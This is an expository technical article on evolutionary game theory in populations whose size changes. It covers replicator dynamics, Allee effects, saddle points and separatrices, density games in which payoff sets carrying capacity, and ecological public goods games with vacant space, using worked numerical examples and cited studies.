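# Evolutionary games with changing population size: how starting conditions decide between extinction, one strategy and coexistence

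## Population size, strategy mix and stable outcomes: the basic ideas

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members follow different strategies, or ways of behaving, and in which each member's success depends on how the others behave. For example, an animal that fights for food does well when most of its neighbours are timid and badly when most of them fight. Strategies that lead to more offspring spread, and as they spread they change the conditions for every other strategy. The field began in biology, and economists and other social scientists now use it too.

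The classical theory describes changes in strategy frequency, the share of the population that plays a given strategy. It mostly leaves out population density, the number of individuals or the share of available places they occupy. In many real populations the two change together. A colony with few cooperators (individuals that give up some of their own fitness to benefit others) may shrink, and its smaller size may raise or lower the payoff from cooperating. Models that include both quantities often have several stable outcomes under the same parameters, a property known as multistability. Depending on the starting numbers, the population may die out, one strategy may take over, or strategies may coexist.

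### Payoffs as births and deaths

The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. Two Hawks fight, a Dove gives way to a Hawk, and two Doves share. In the textbook version, a Hawk gets a benefit G against a Dove and (G − C)/2 against another Hawk, where C is the cost of a fight. Argasinski and Broom (2012), in *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game*, object that G and C usually have no stated units, so nobody can measure them. They replace the single payoff table with two tables of quantities that a field biologist could measure. The first gives the chance of surviving each kind of meeting, which is below 1 only when Hawk meets Hawk. The second gives the expected number of newborns, which is W for a Hawk that meets a Dove, none for that Dove, and W/2 each when two Hawks or two Doves meet.

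If strategy i produces W_i newborns per head and loses a fraction d_i of its members to death in each unit of time, its numbers n_i change at the rate

dn_i/dt = n_i (W_i − d_i).

The bracket is the growth rate per head, written w_i from here on, and serves as the payoff. The order of events can also matter. If animals fight before they mate, those killed leave no offspring, so the birth term must count only the offspring of survivors.

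Argasinski and Broom limit population growth by letting crowding act on births alone. If n of K places to live are occupied, only a fraction 1 − n/K of newborns survive, which is the share of places still vacant. Crowding cuts every strategy's births by the same proportion, but it can still change which strategy grows faster. Suppose strategy A has 3 newborns per head and a death rate of 1, while strategy B has 2 newborns per head and a death rate of 0.5. In a nearly empty habitat, A grows at 2 per head and B at 1.5. With half the places full, births halve and both grow at 0.5. With three quarters full, A shrinks at 0.25 per head while B holds steady. A therefore gains ground on B until the habitat is half full and loses ground after that, although no individual has changed its behaviour.

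*The ecogenetic link between demography and evolution* (Kokko and López-Sepulcre, 2007) distinguishes ordinary crowding, which affects everyone's prospects equally, from a true density feedback, in which density affects some types more than others and so alters selection, which in turn alters density. One example is an experiment by Bull and colleagues (2006) with viruses that infect bacteria. At first the viruses were sparse, and those that multiplied fast spread because an infected cell seldom held a rival. Their spread raised viral density until most cells held several viruses. Selection then favoured viruses that could exclude or exploit competitors over those that multiplied fast.

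### The replicator equation

Most of evolutionary game theory rests on an equation that Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Let q_i be the frequency of strategy i and w̄ the average payoff in the population. The replicator equation is

dq_i/dt = q_i (w_i − w̄).

A strategy with an above-average payoff becomes more common, at a rate proportional to its advantage. For two strategies, with q the frequency of the first, this reduces to

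dq/dt = q(1 − q)(w1 − w2).

The factor q(1 − q) is zero when either strategy is absent, so a missing strategy cannot appear. Otherwise, the sign of w1 − w2 determines the direction of change. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that a two-strategy game of this type has only three outcomes, apart from the trivial case in which the payoffs are always equal. If one strategy has the higher payoff at every mix, it takes over. If each has the higher payoff when it is rare, the two coexist. If each has the higher payoff when it is common, the population is bistable, so the starting mix determines which strategy takes over.

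The stag hunt, a game about joint effort, is bistable, so its outcome depends on starting conditions even when only frequencies change. A hunter who goes after a stag earns 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who goes after a hare always earns 3. If a fraction q of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4q on average, so stag hunting gives the higher payoff when q is above three quarters. A population that starts above this threshold ends with everyone hunting stag, and one that starts below it ends with everyone hunting hare.

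The replicator equation does not include population size. In the usual interpretation, the death rate adjusts continuously to keep the total population constant. *Density games* (Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2013) follows this interpretation.

### Letting the population grow and shrink

Removing that assumption takes only a few lines of algebra. Let n1 and n2 be the numbers playing each strategy, n their total, and q = n1/n. Each group grows at its own rate per head:

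dn1/dt = w1 n1 and dn2/dt = w2 n2.

Adding the two gives the density equation,

dn/dt = n [q w1 + (1 − q) w2] = n w̄.

The rule for differentiating a quotient, applied to n1/n, gives dq/dt = q w1 − q w̄. Since w1 − w̄ equals (1 − q)(w1 − w2), the frequency equation is

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(w1 − w2).

This is the two-strategy replicator equation again, with one difference: w1 and w2 may now depend on n as well as on q.

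If the payoffs w1 and w2 do not depend on the population size n, the frequency equation can be solved by itself, and the population then grows or shrinks exponentially, with no positive equilibrium size. The frequencies alone do not determine whether it grows or shrinks. *Beyond replicator dynamics* (Křivan, Galanthay and Cressman, 2018) gives two versions of the Hawk–Dove game as an example. The second version subtracts the same constant from every payoff in the first, which leaves the difference w1 − w2 and the stable mix unchanged. With the values used in the paper's simulations, that mix is half Hawks and half Doves. The average growth rate at this mix is +0.5 per head in the first version, so the population expands without limit, and −0.5 in the second, so the population dies out.

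If payoffs do depend on n, neither equation can be solved alone, because the sign of w1 − w2 at a given mix may change with n, and the growth of n depends on the mix. The two equations can be partly separated when the strategies differ only slightly in their birth and death rates. Gerlee (2022), in *Weak Selection and the Separation of Eco-evo Time Scales using Perturbation Analysis*, shows that the population then settles to a steady size while the mix barely changes. Afterwards the mix changes slowly, and the size adjusts with it. If several stable sizes exist for the initial mix, the starting size still determines which one the population reaches. When strategies differ a good deal, as in many games about cooperation, both equations have to be tracked together.

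### Stability and basins in one variable

An equilibrium is a state at which nothing changes. It matters in practice only if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and linear stability analysis is the test for that. The simplest case has a single variable. Let x be population density as a share of the available places, and let

dx/dt = s x(x − 0.2)(1 − x),

where s is a positive number that sets the overall speed. The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, x = 0.2 and x = 1, and these are the three equilibria. Near each of them a small displacement grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the slope of the right-hand side there. The slopes are −0.2s at 0, 0.16s at 0.2 and −0.8s at 1. A negative slope means that displacements die away, so the empty state and the full state are both stable. A positive slope means that they grow, so the state at 0.2 is unstable.

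An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end at it. Here a population that starts below 0.2 dies out and one that starts above 0.2 fills the habitat, so the unstable equilibrium is the boundary between two basins. Growth per head in this model is s(x − 0.2)(1 − x), which rises with density until x reaches 0.6. Ecologists call this rise at low density an Allee effect. It produces an extinction threshold when growth per head is negative in very small populations, as it is here.

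If s increases from 1 to 10, every slope becomes ten times as large, and the population recovers from a small disturbance ten times as fast. But the boundary between the basins does not move, so a start at 0.19 still leads to extinction and a start at 0.21 to a full habitat. Linear analysis therefore shows which outcomes are possible, but the basins are needed to determine which one occurs from a given start.

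A basin can also shrink while the slope at its equilibrium stays the same. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, describe a simple model of the Amazon in which forest grows only where tree cover exceeds a critical level, because trees help to bring their own rain. Above that level, cover C follows dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − mC, where r is the growth rate and m the death rate. Below it, the trees only die. The forest equilibrium is at 1 − m/r and its slope is m − r, whatever the critical level is. With r = 1 and m = 0.2, forest settles at 80 per cent cover with a slope of −0.8. If drought raises the critical level from 10 to 70 per cent, the slope doesn't change, but the forest's basin shrinks from nine tenths of the possible states to three tenths. The forest still recovers from small disturbances as quickly as before, so ecologists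 who look for slower recovery as an early warning of collapse would not see it. Menck and colleagues propose using the basin's volume, which they estimate from random starting points, as a separate measure of stability.

A population can thus end in a different state if a shock carries it across the boundary or if a change in conditions moves the boundary past it. Gruemm drew this distinction in *Stable Manifolds and Separatrices* (1975), where he related the resilience of an ecological system to its basins and to how they shift with outside conditions. A shock of any size leaves the long-run outcome unchanged if the state stays inside its basin.

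The outcome with the largest basin is not necessarily the best one. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study a population of fixed size in which each player follows a set sequence of cooperation and defection, and a pair starts again whenever their actions differ. Several sequences are stable, and the cooperative ones all begin with a spell of mutual defection. Sequences with shorter spells earn both players more, but those with longer spells have larger basins. Starting numbers also matter a great deal. For example, when sequences have five actions, payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for exploiting a cooperator, and later rewards are barely discounted, players who defect four times and cooperate from then on lose ground to pure defectors only if the defectors outnumber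 them by more than six to one.

### Two variables: the Jacobian and the saddle

When frequency and density both change, behaviour near an equilibrium depends on four slopes instead of one. These slopes form the Jacobian matrix, which records how dq/dt and dn/dt each respond to a small change in q and in n. Its two eigenvalues, if real, are the exponential rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink, each along its own direction in the plane of q and n. If the eigenvalues are complex, the state spirals inwards when their real part is negative and outwards when it is positive.

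There is no need to compute the eigenvalues to know their signs. Let T be the trace of the matrix (the sum of the two entries on its main diagonal) and D its determinant (the product of those two entries minus the product of the other two). The eigenvalues λ solve

λ² − Tλ + D = 0,

so they add up to T and multiply to D. If T is negative and D positive, both have negative real parts and the equilibrium is stable. If D is negative, the eigenvalues are real and have opposite signs. The equilibrium then attracts along one direction and repels along another, and its name is a saddle. If T and D are both positive, the equilibrium is unstable. When D is zero, or T is zero with D positive, the linear test gives no verdict.

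The test is even simpler when only one strategy is present. If everyone plays strategy 2 and the population size is steady, then w2 = 0. One eigenvalue is w1, the growth rate of a few newcomers who play strategy 1. The other is n times the rate at which w2 changes with n. The equilibrium is stable if the newcomers decline in number and if adding more strategy 2 players lowers the growth rate of that strategy.

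The Hawk–Dove model of Křivan and colleagues shows what a saddle does in practice. They drop the usual assumption that everyone always has an opponent. Animals search, meet at random, contest a resource and part again, and all of this happens fast compared with births and deaths. In one of their cases, a single animal of either type loses 1 unit of growth per unit of time, while contests pay as in the version with unlimited expansion. If the pairing rate and the length of a contest are both 1, a population of n contains S single animals, with n = S + S². The two growth rates then satisfy

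w1 − w2 = (1 − 2q) S/(S + 1) and w̄ = [S(1 − 2q²) − 1]/(S + 1),

where q is the frequency of Hawks.

In a very small population nearly everyone is single, and growth per head is close to −1. In a large one nearly everyone is in a contest, and at an even mix growth per head approaches +0.5. This Allee effect arises from the difficulty of finding a partner and is not built into the payoffs. Population size and strategy mix are both constant when half the animals are Hawks and n = 6. The Jacobian there has top row (−1/3, 0) and bottom row (−8, 1/5). Its trace is −2/15 and its determinant is −1/15, so the equilibrium is a saddle. The eigenvalue −1/3 reflects the mix returning to even, and the eigenvalue 1/5 reflects a population slightly above or below six moving further away.

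The states that flow exactly into the saddle form a curve through it called the separatrix, which separates two basins. On one side the population dies out, and on the other it grows without limit, because this version of the model contains no crowding. The size a population needs to survive rises with its share of Hawks, because Hawks lower average growth by fighting each other. It is just under five animals at 40 per cent Hawks, six at 50 per cent and nearly eight at 60 per cent. Seven animals, for example, multiply if half are Hawks but die out if 60 per cent are, so predicting the outcome requires both the size and the mix.

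### Tracing the separatrix

A separatrix rarely has a formula, though symmetry sometimes makes one possible. In *Theory of epigenetic switching due to stochastic histone mark loss* (2024), which models chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, the separatrix is the line where the two variables are equal. In most models, the curve has to be traced numerically, starting from the saddle.

One can trace the separatrix by starting very close to the saddle, along its stable direction, and running the equations backwards in time. In the Hawk–Dove example, n changes by 15 animals per unit of q along that direction, so one can start from q = 0.501 with n = 6.015 and, on the other side, from q = 0.499 with n = 5.985. Both eigenvalues change sign when time runs backwards, so the path moves away from the saddle along the separatrix, and near the saddle small errors to either side of the curve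 shrink. Running forwards from a guess works badly because any error grows and the path soon veers off to one attractor or the other.

An alternative is to write the separatrix as a power series around the saddle. *Steady State Reduction of generalized Lotka-Volterra systems in the microbiome* (2018) does this for a standard model of two competing species and reports that it is considerably faster than numerical integration. But the series is most accurate near the saddle, so the far ends of the curve may still need backward integration.

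Both techniques require the saddle's location. *Reliable approximation of separatrix manifolds in competition models with safety niches* (2014) uses a method that needs only the outcomes of simulations. The method takes two starting points that lead to different equilibria, tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends still lead to different equilibria, and repeats until the interval is tiny. Many such searches give a set of boundary points, and a smooth curve can be fitted through them. This takes many more simulations than a single backward run, but it also works with three populations, where the boundary is a surface that one path cannot cover.

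## Games in which payoff sets the carrying capacity

In most evolutionary games, payoff is a growth rate, so a strategy with a higher payoff multiplies faster. But a strategy can also do well by tolerating crowding, for instance because its players need less food or fight off competitors better. Novak and colleagues base their density games on this. In these games, payoff sets a strategy's carrying capacity, the total density at which its players just replace themselves, and has no effect on how fast they multiply in an empty habitat.

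### The model and its equilibria

Suppose a player of strategy 1 earns a against its own kind and b against strategy 2, while a player of strategy 2 earns c against strategy 1 and d against its own kind. All four payoffs are positive and have the units of density. If q is the frequency of strategy 1, the average payoffs are

K1 = aq + b(1 − q) and K2 = cq + d(1 − q).

The numbers playing each strategy then follow

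dn1/dt = r1 n1 (1 − n/K1) and dn2/dt = r2 n2 (1 − n/K2),

where n is the total density and the positive constants r1 and r2 are the growth rates in an empty habitat. Each strategy grows while n is below its carrying capacity and shrinks while n is above it.

Extinction is an unstable equilibrium of these equations. K1 and K2 are averages of payoffs, so neither can fall below the smallest entry in the payoff table, and both strategies grow whenever n is below that entry, whatever their proportions. Near zero density, crowding is negligible and the eigenvalues are r1 and r2, both positive. A population of any size therefore recovers in these equations. *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations* (Huang, Hauert and Traulsen, 2015), however, studies a version with random births and deaths, in which a small population may die out by chance.

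Small populations are safe in these models because payoff does not affect growth at low density. *Coordination games in cancer* (Bayer, Gatenby and colleagues, 2022) instead lets payoff affect growth at every size, in a tumour with two cell types that each do best among their own kind. The growth rate is multiplied by payoff and by a factor that is negative below a threshold size, which creates an Allee effect. The tumour can therefore go extinct as well as end up with only one cell type. The size it needs to survive also depends on its mix of cells. With the paper's parameter values and a carrying capacity of 100, a tumour containing only the fitter type grows once its size exceeds about 12. An evenly mixed tumour shrinks unless its size exceeds about 31, because its cells often meet the other type.

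In a density game, strategy 1 alone settles at density a and strategy 2 alone at density d. If a few players of strategy 2 join a population of strategy 1 at density a, nearly everyone they meet plays strategy 1, so their carrying capacity is c. Their growth rate, r2(1 − a/c), is one eigenvalue of the equilibrium and is negative when a > c. The other eigenvalue, −r1, describes the population's return to density a after a disturbance in its size. Strategy 1 alone is therefore stable when a > c, and by the same argument strategy 2 alone is stable when d > b.

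These conditions are the same as in the replicator equation, where newcomers to a population of strategy 1 decline if c is less than a. The two models agree because the residents' density equals their payoff. Newcomers increase if their carrying capacity exceeds the current density, which means that their payoff exceeds the residents' payoff. The growth rates r1 and r2 affect only how quickly newcomers disappear or spread.

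An equilibrium with both strategies present requires K1 = K2 = n. Equal payoffs are also the condition for a mixed equilibrium in the replicator equation, so the frequency is the same in both models:

q* = (d − b)/(a − c + d − b).

The density game adds a population size,

n* = (ad − bc)/(a − c + d − b).

Neither depends on r1 or r2. A mixed equilibrium exists only if a − c and d − b have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, one strategy takes over whenever it is present at the start. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defectors displace cooperators even though cooperators alone would reach a higher density.

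Novak and colleagues illustrate how little a fast growth rate helps a strategy with a lower payoff. They give strategy 1 a growth rate of 50 and strategy 2 a growth rate of 1. Every payoff is 10, except that strategy 1 earns 9.9 against itself. Strategy 1 grows quickly until the total density is close to 10, while strategy 2 hardly changes in number. Strategy 2 then slowly replaces strategy 1 because it earns a slightly higher payoff. Growth rates influence the outcome much more when both single-strategy states are stable.

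### A coordination game with equal growth rates

In a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, each strategy has the higher payoff when it is common. With a = 5, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, both single-strategy equilibria are stable because a > c and d > b. The population settles at density 5 if everyone plays strategy 1 and at density 2 if everyone plays strategy 2.

The carrying capacities are K1 = 1 + 4q and K2 = 2 + q, where q is the fraction of the population playing strategy 1. Both equal 7/3 at q = 1/3. The mixed equilibrium therefore has a total density of 7/3, with densities of 7/9 for strategy 1 and 14/9 for strategy 2.

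If both growth rates equal r, the Jacobian in q and n at this point has top row (2r/7, 0) and bottom row (2r, −r). Because of the zero, a small change in density alone does not affect the mix, and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 2r/7 and −r. One is positive and the other negative, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle. Density returns to 7/3 after a disturbance, but any deviation of the mix from one third grows.

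The separatrix follows from the frequency equation. With equal growth rates it becomes

dq/dt = [rn/(K1K2)] q(1 − q)(K1 − K2).

The factor in square brackets is always positive, so density affects the speed of change but not its direction. In the example K1 − K2 = 3q − 1, so strategy 1 gains above a frequency of one third and loses below it. The boundary is the line

n2 = 2n1,

which runs from the empty state through the saddle and on to arbitrarily high densities. A population that starts on the line stays on it and approaches the saddle.

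Only the starting mix affects the outcome here. A population with 40 per cent of strategy 1 ends at density 5 whether it starts at density 0.01 or at density 10, and one with 30 per cent ends at density 2 from either start. A sparse population takes longer to reach its final state, because at density 0.01 crowding is so weak that payoffs hardly affect growth. Both strategies multiply at nearly the same rate, so the mix stays almost constant until the habitat begins to fill.

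### Unequal growth rates bend the separatrix

Now let r1 = 2 and r2 = 1, with the same payoffs. All the equilibria keep the same positions and stability. The two single-strategy states are still stable, and the mixed equilibrium is still a saddle, with eigenvalues of about −1.16 and 0.49. However, some populations now end in a different state than before.

A population with 30 per cent of strategy 1 ends in strategy 1 alone if its total density is 0.01 at the start. With the same mix at a density of 7/3, it ends in strategy 2 alone. The reason is visible in the frequency equation, which for unequal growth rates is

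dq/dt = q(1 − q)[(r1 − r2) − n(r1/K1 − r2/K2)].

Near zero density the second term in the square brackets vanishes, leaving dq/dt = q(1 − q)(r1 − r2), so the strategy with the higher growth rate increases its share whatever the payoffs are. If density starts at 0.01, strategy 1 rises from 30 per cent of the population to one third in about 0.15 units of time, while total density reaches only about 0.012. From then on strategy 1 also has the higher payoff. By the time density reaches 1, nearly 90 per cent of the population plays it.

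At a starting density of 7/3 there is no such period of free growth. When 30 per cent of the population plays strategy 1, the carrying capacities are 2.2 for strategy 1 and 2.3 for strategy 2, so both are slightly overcrowded. Strategy 1 shrinks at about 0.12 per head and strategy 2 at about 0.01. As strategy 1's share falls, its payoff falls further below strategy 2's, and the population ends at density 2 with only strategy 2 left.

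Between these two starts lies a curved separatrix. Backward integration from the saddle gives the share of strategy 1 that a population needs at each starting density in order to end in strategy 1:

| Starting density | Share needed, r1 = r2 | Share needed, r1 = 2 and r2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | about 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 33% | about 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | about 16% |
| 1 | 33% | about 23% |
| 7/3 | 33% | 33% |
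| 4 | 33% | about 40% |

Near the empty state, the boundary is close to a parabola, here roughly n1 = 0.6 n2². This is because, while crowding is negligible, n1 grows in proportion to e^(2t) and n2 in proportion to e^t, so the ratio of n1 to n2² stays constant. In a very sparse founding population, even a tiny minority of the faster strategy can therefore become the majority by the time crowding sets in.

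In the last row of the table, where the population starts above its carrying capacity, the faster strategy needs a larger share than it would with equal growth rates. This is because the constant r1 multiplies strategy 1's whole growth equation, including the crowding term, so doubling r1 doubles the speed of decline in an overcrowded population as well as the speed of growth in a sparse one.

Fassoni and Braga (2019), in *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations*, prove that the boundary bends in the same way in the Lotka–Volterra model of two competing species, where each species has a fixed carrying capacity and a fixed sensitivity to the other's numbers. When competition between the species is stronger than competition within them, either can exclude the other. The boundary is a straight line only if the growth rates are equal. Otherwise it roughly follows a power curve through the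 saddle point, with the ratio of the growth rates as its exponent. Fast growth therefore helps a species when both start scarce but hurts it when it starts abundant.

The extreme cases in their theorem show how much relative growth rates can matter. Suppose an invader arrives when a native species is at its carrying capacity, and that each species, with density measured as a share of its own carrying capacity, suffers twice as much from the other as from itself. With equal growth rates, the invader wins only if it arrives in numbers above its own carrying capacity. If the invader grows far more slowly than the native, the number it needs falls towards one third of that capacity. If the native grows far more slowly, no number of invaders is enough, because they die back from overcrowding before the native population has changed much.

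Whether real populations behave like this depends on an assumption about carrying capacity. Huang and colleagues argue that carrying capacity is not independent of the growth rate, because it results from births, deaths and competition together. In their model, payoffs determine how likely an individual is to survive a contest. If a type's birth rate minus its natural death rate doubles and everything else stays the same, its equilibrium density also doubles. They point to laboratory experiments that found the same relationship.

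For the coordination game, their equations give a different result from those of Novak and colleagues. If strategy 1's growth rate doubles, a population of strategy 1 alone settles at density 10 instead of 5. A few strategy 1 players in a population of strategy 2 then neither grow nor decline in number, and any further increase in their growth rate lets them invade. Fast enough growth thus removes one of the two stable outcomes, which it can never do in a density game. Fast growth is a disadvantage in crowded populations only if fast breeders also lose more to crowding, but it is an advantage in sparse populations either way, since crowding hardly matters there.

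### When coexistence turns into a cycle

If a < c and d < b, each strategy has the higher payoff when it is rare, so under the replicator equation the population always settles at the mixed equilibrium. The same happens in a density game with equal growth rates. With unequal growth rates, both strategies still persist, but their numbers may never settle.

The determinant and trace of the Jacobian at the mixed equilibrium show when this happens. The determinant is

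D = −(a − c)(d − b) r1r2/(ad − bc).

In a coordination game D is negative for all growth rates, which is why the mixed equilibrium there is always a saddle. In the coexistence case ad − bc is negative and D is positive, so stability depends on the trace. The trace condition of Novak and colleagues is easiest to read in terms of n1* and n2*, the densities of the two strategies at the mixed equilibrium, and their total n*. The mixture is stable if

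r1 n1*(2n* − a) + r2 n2*(2n* − d) > 0

and unstable if the left-hand side is negative. It can be negative only if a or d is more than twice n*. In other words, one of the strategies must be able to live alone at more than double the density of the mixture.

Such a strategy raises the carrying capacity of the players around it. If it is strategy 2, an extra player of strategy 2 takes up room but also improves the average payoff of the others. When d is greater than 2n*, the effect on payoff is stronger near the mixed equilibrium, so a rise in the number of strategy 2 players makes strategy 2 grow faster. The limits that strategy 1 places on its own growth counteract this feedback, unless strategy 2 responds much faster than strategy 1.

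The example in *Density games* has a = 0.8, b = 10, c = 1 and d = 9. At the mixed equilibrium, five sixths of the population plays strategy 1 and the total density is 7/3, while strategy 2 alone would have a density of 9. With r1 = 1, the mixture is stable when 4.64 − 1.04 r2 > 0, which means r2 must be below about 4.46. Once r2 exceeds about 2, the eigenvalues are complex and the population spirals back to the mixture. At about 4.46 their real part reaches zero, and above that value disturbances grow. This is a Hopf bifurcation, a point at which an equilibrium changes stability and a cycle appears or disappears. Here a stable cycle appears, with a period of about 11 time units near the bifurcation.

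With r2 = 5, the frequencies of the two strategies cycle. When strategy 1 is very common, both carrying capacities are close to 1, but strategy 2's is slightly higher, so strategy 2 spreads. This raises both capacities, which lets strategy 2 grow quickly. Once strategy 2 is very common, the capacities are close to 10 for strategy 1 and 9 for strategy 2, so strategy 1 slowly gains. Its spread lowers both capacities again, leaving the population overcrowded. Strategy 2 then declines much faster than strategy 1, so strategy 1 becomes common again.

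In the coexistence game, simulations that start near either single-strategy state end on the same cycle, and the starting point affects only when the peaks occur. Unequal growth rates can replace this game's single attractor with another, whereas in the coordination game they move the boundary between two fixed attractors.

In the ordinary Lotka–Volterra competition model, growth rates can destabilise a mixture only if it contains at least three species, as Löffler and Lischke (2023) note in *Changing relative intrinsic growth rates of species alter the stability of species communities*. With two species and fixed competition coefficients, the trace of the Jacobian is always negative because each species limits its own growth. In a density game, growth rates can destabilise a mixture of two strategies because the carrying capacities change with its composition.

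Cycles can still occur when the growth equations take a different form, but the range of growth rates that produces them changes. Novak and colleagues also analyse a version in which crowding reduces births and each individual dies at a constant rate of 1. All their theorems still hold, with the same conditions on the payoffs. The constants β1 and β2 now stand for the birth rates in an empty habitat, and 1 − 1/β1 and 1 − 1/β2 replace r1 and r2 in the trace condition. Neither quantity can exceed 1, however high the birth rate. With the payoffs of the example, a cycle is therefore possible only if strategy 1's birth rate in an empty habitat is less than about 1.29 times its death rate. Above that, the mixture is stable however fast strategy 2 breeds.

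## Public goods games with vacant space

A population cannot die out in a density game, because payoff matters only once the habitat begins to fill. In games about joint effort, small populations can die out because players need partners, which are hardest to find when there are few players. The standard model of joint effort is the public goods game, in which each cooperator in a group of N players contributes 1 to a common pool and defectors contribute nothing. The pool grows by a factor r, and all N players share it equally. Some yeast cells similarly release an enzyme that breaks sugar down into a form their neighbours can also eat.

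If everyone contributes, everyone gains r − 1. But a player gets back only r/N of its own contribution, so it does better by not contributing when r < N. With groups of fixed size, the replicator equation therefore predicts that defectors take over if r < N and cooperators take over if r > N.

Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, studied an ecological public goods game in which sparse populations form smaller groups and payoffs add to the birth rate. Their analysis missed some possible outcomes, which they added in a correction later that year. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, then analysed the model in full.

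### How vacant space changes the payoffs

Let x and y be the densities of cooperators and defectors, as shares of the available places, and let z = 1 − x − y be the vacant space. The densities follow

dx/dt = x[z(fC + b) − d] and dy/dt = y[z(fD + b) − d],

and z falls by as much as x and y together rise. Here fC and fD are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, b is a baseline birth rate that does not depend on the game, and d is the death rate. The factor z appears because a newborn needs a vacant place.

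Groups form at random. Each player joins a group with N − 1 other places, and each of those places is filled with probability 1 − z and empty with probability z. The group then has S members with probability

P(S) = C(N − 1, S − 1) (1 − z)^(S−1) z^(N−S),

where C(N − 1, S − 1) is the number of ways to choose which of the other places are filled. A player without any partners earns nothing.

Groups form at random, so cooperators and defectors can expect the same contributions from their partners, and their expected payoffs differ only because cooperators also contribute. In a group of S players, a cooperator pays 1 and gets back r/S from that payment. With r = 4, the cooperator gets back one half in a full group of eight, a net loss of one half, and 2 in a group of two, a net gain of 1.

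Let F(z) be the average payoff of a defector minus that of a cooperator. It is the average of 1 − r/S over all groups with at least two members:

F(z) = Σ P(S)(1 − r/S), for S from 2 to N.

This sum has a short form. The probabilities of all groups with at least two members add up to 1 − z^(N−1). For the other part of the sum, C(N − 1, S − 1)/S equals C(N, S)/N, so the terms P(S)/S add up to (1 − z^N)/[N(1 − z)] if groups of one are included, and the share of those groups is z^(N−1). Putting the parts together gives

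F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z).

Defectors increase relative to cooperators when F is positive and decrease when it is negative. With N = 8 and r = 4, F is 0.5 in a full habitat, zero at a density of about 0.48 and −0.45 at a density of 0.2. F approaches zero again as the population vanishes, because hardly anyone then has a partner.

Cooperators can increase their share of the population even though defectors earn more in every mixed group. Suppose r = 4, all groups are pairs, and half the players cooperate. In a mixed pair, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 2. But two cooperators earn 3 each when paired, and two defectors earn 0, so cooperators average 2 and defectors 1. *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, a tutorial on Hauert's EvoLudo website, calls this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in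 the whole population.

If q is the frequency of cooperators and n = 1 − z is the total density, the model becomes

dq/dt = −z q(1 − q) F(z),

dn/dt = n{z[b + q(r − 1)(1 − z^(N−1))] − d}.

The second equation contains the average payoff, q(r − 1)(1 − z^(N−1)). Each cooperator adds r − 1 to its group's total earnings if it has at least one partner, which happens with probability 1 − z^(N−1).

These equations describe a negative feedback loop. In a dense population groups are large, so defectors spread. This lowers the average payoff, and births fall below deaths. The population thins and groups shrink until cooperators spread, which raises births again. If the death rate instead adjusted to keep density constant, the sign of F would never change and one strategy would take over, as in the replicator equation.

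### When extinction is stable

In a nearly empty habitat, vacant space is close to 1 and both payoffs are close to zero. Both strategies then grow at b − d per head, and both eigenvalues at the extinction equilibrium equal this rate. Extinction is therefore linearly stable if d > b and unstable if d < b, regardless of the return on cooperation, r.

Defectors on their own earn nothing from the game at any density. They settle at a density of 1 − d/b if b is greater than d, and otherwise they die out.

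Cooperators on their own can survive a higher death rate, but only if they are numerous enough to find each other. Take N = 8, b = 1, d = 1.2 and r = 4. A population of cooperators has a constant size when z[1 + 3(1 − z⁷)] = 1.2, or

4z − 3z⁸ = 1.2.

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, which correspond to densities of about 0.010 and 0.70. A population that starts below 0.010 dies out, and one that starts above it settles at 0.70. As in the Hawk–Dove model of Křivan and colleagues, difficulty finding partners causes an Allee effect. At very low density, each 0.01 increase in density raises growth per head by about 0.2.

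Hauert and colleagues show that the two equilibria move towards each other as the death rate d rises and disappear when they meet. Above that death rate, cooperators die out from any starting density. With N = 8, b = 1 and r = 4, the limit is about d = 2.7.

### A stable mixture and its boundary with extinction

The mix of cooperators and defectors is constant only if F(z) = 0. With r = 4 and N = 8, this gives z = 0.517, a density of 0.483. At that density, births balance deaths if 44.5 per cent of the population cooperates. The death rate d affects the share of cooperators but not the density, because d does not appear in F.

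The Jacobian at this point, in q and n, has top row (0, −0.21) and bottom row (0.74, −1.08). The top right entry is negative because higher density favours defectors, and the bottom left entry is positive because more cooperators raise density. The trace is −1.08 and the determinant is 0.16, giving eigenvalues of about −0.17 and −0.90, so the mixture is stable. Extinction is also stable, with both eigenvalues equal to −0.2, so the population can either die out or settle at the mixture.

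Both cooperator-only equilibria are saddles once defectors can appear. At density 0.70, groups are large and rare defectors increase at a rate of about 0.09 per head. At density 0.010, groups are so small that rare defectors decline at a rate of about 0.07 per head, while any deviation in density grows at a rate of about 0.19. The separatrix between the mixture and extinction therefore ends at the low-density saddle.

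Backward integration from the low-density saddle gives the share of cooperators that a population needs to survive at each starting density:

| Starting density | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| 0.010 or less | no share is enough |
| 0.012 | about 84% |
| 0.015 | about 63% |
| 0.02 | about 43% |
| 0.03 | about 25% |
| 0.05 | about 12% |
| 0.1 | about 4% |
| 0.2 | about 1.7% |
| 0.5 | about 1.1% |
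| 1 | about 1.2% |

Sparse populations need many cooperators to survive because the few groups that form must earn enough to offset deaths. Dense populations need very few, although they shrink at first. If the habitat starts full and 2 per cent of the population cooperates, density falls to about 0.06 while the share of cooperators rises to about a quarter. Births then match deaths, and the population recovers and settles at the mixture. If only 1 per cent cooperates at the start, the population dies out because it becomes too sparse before cooperators are common enough.

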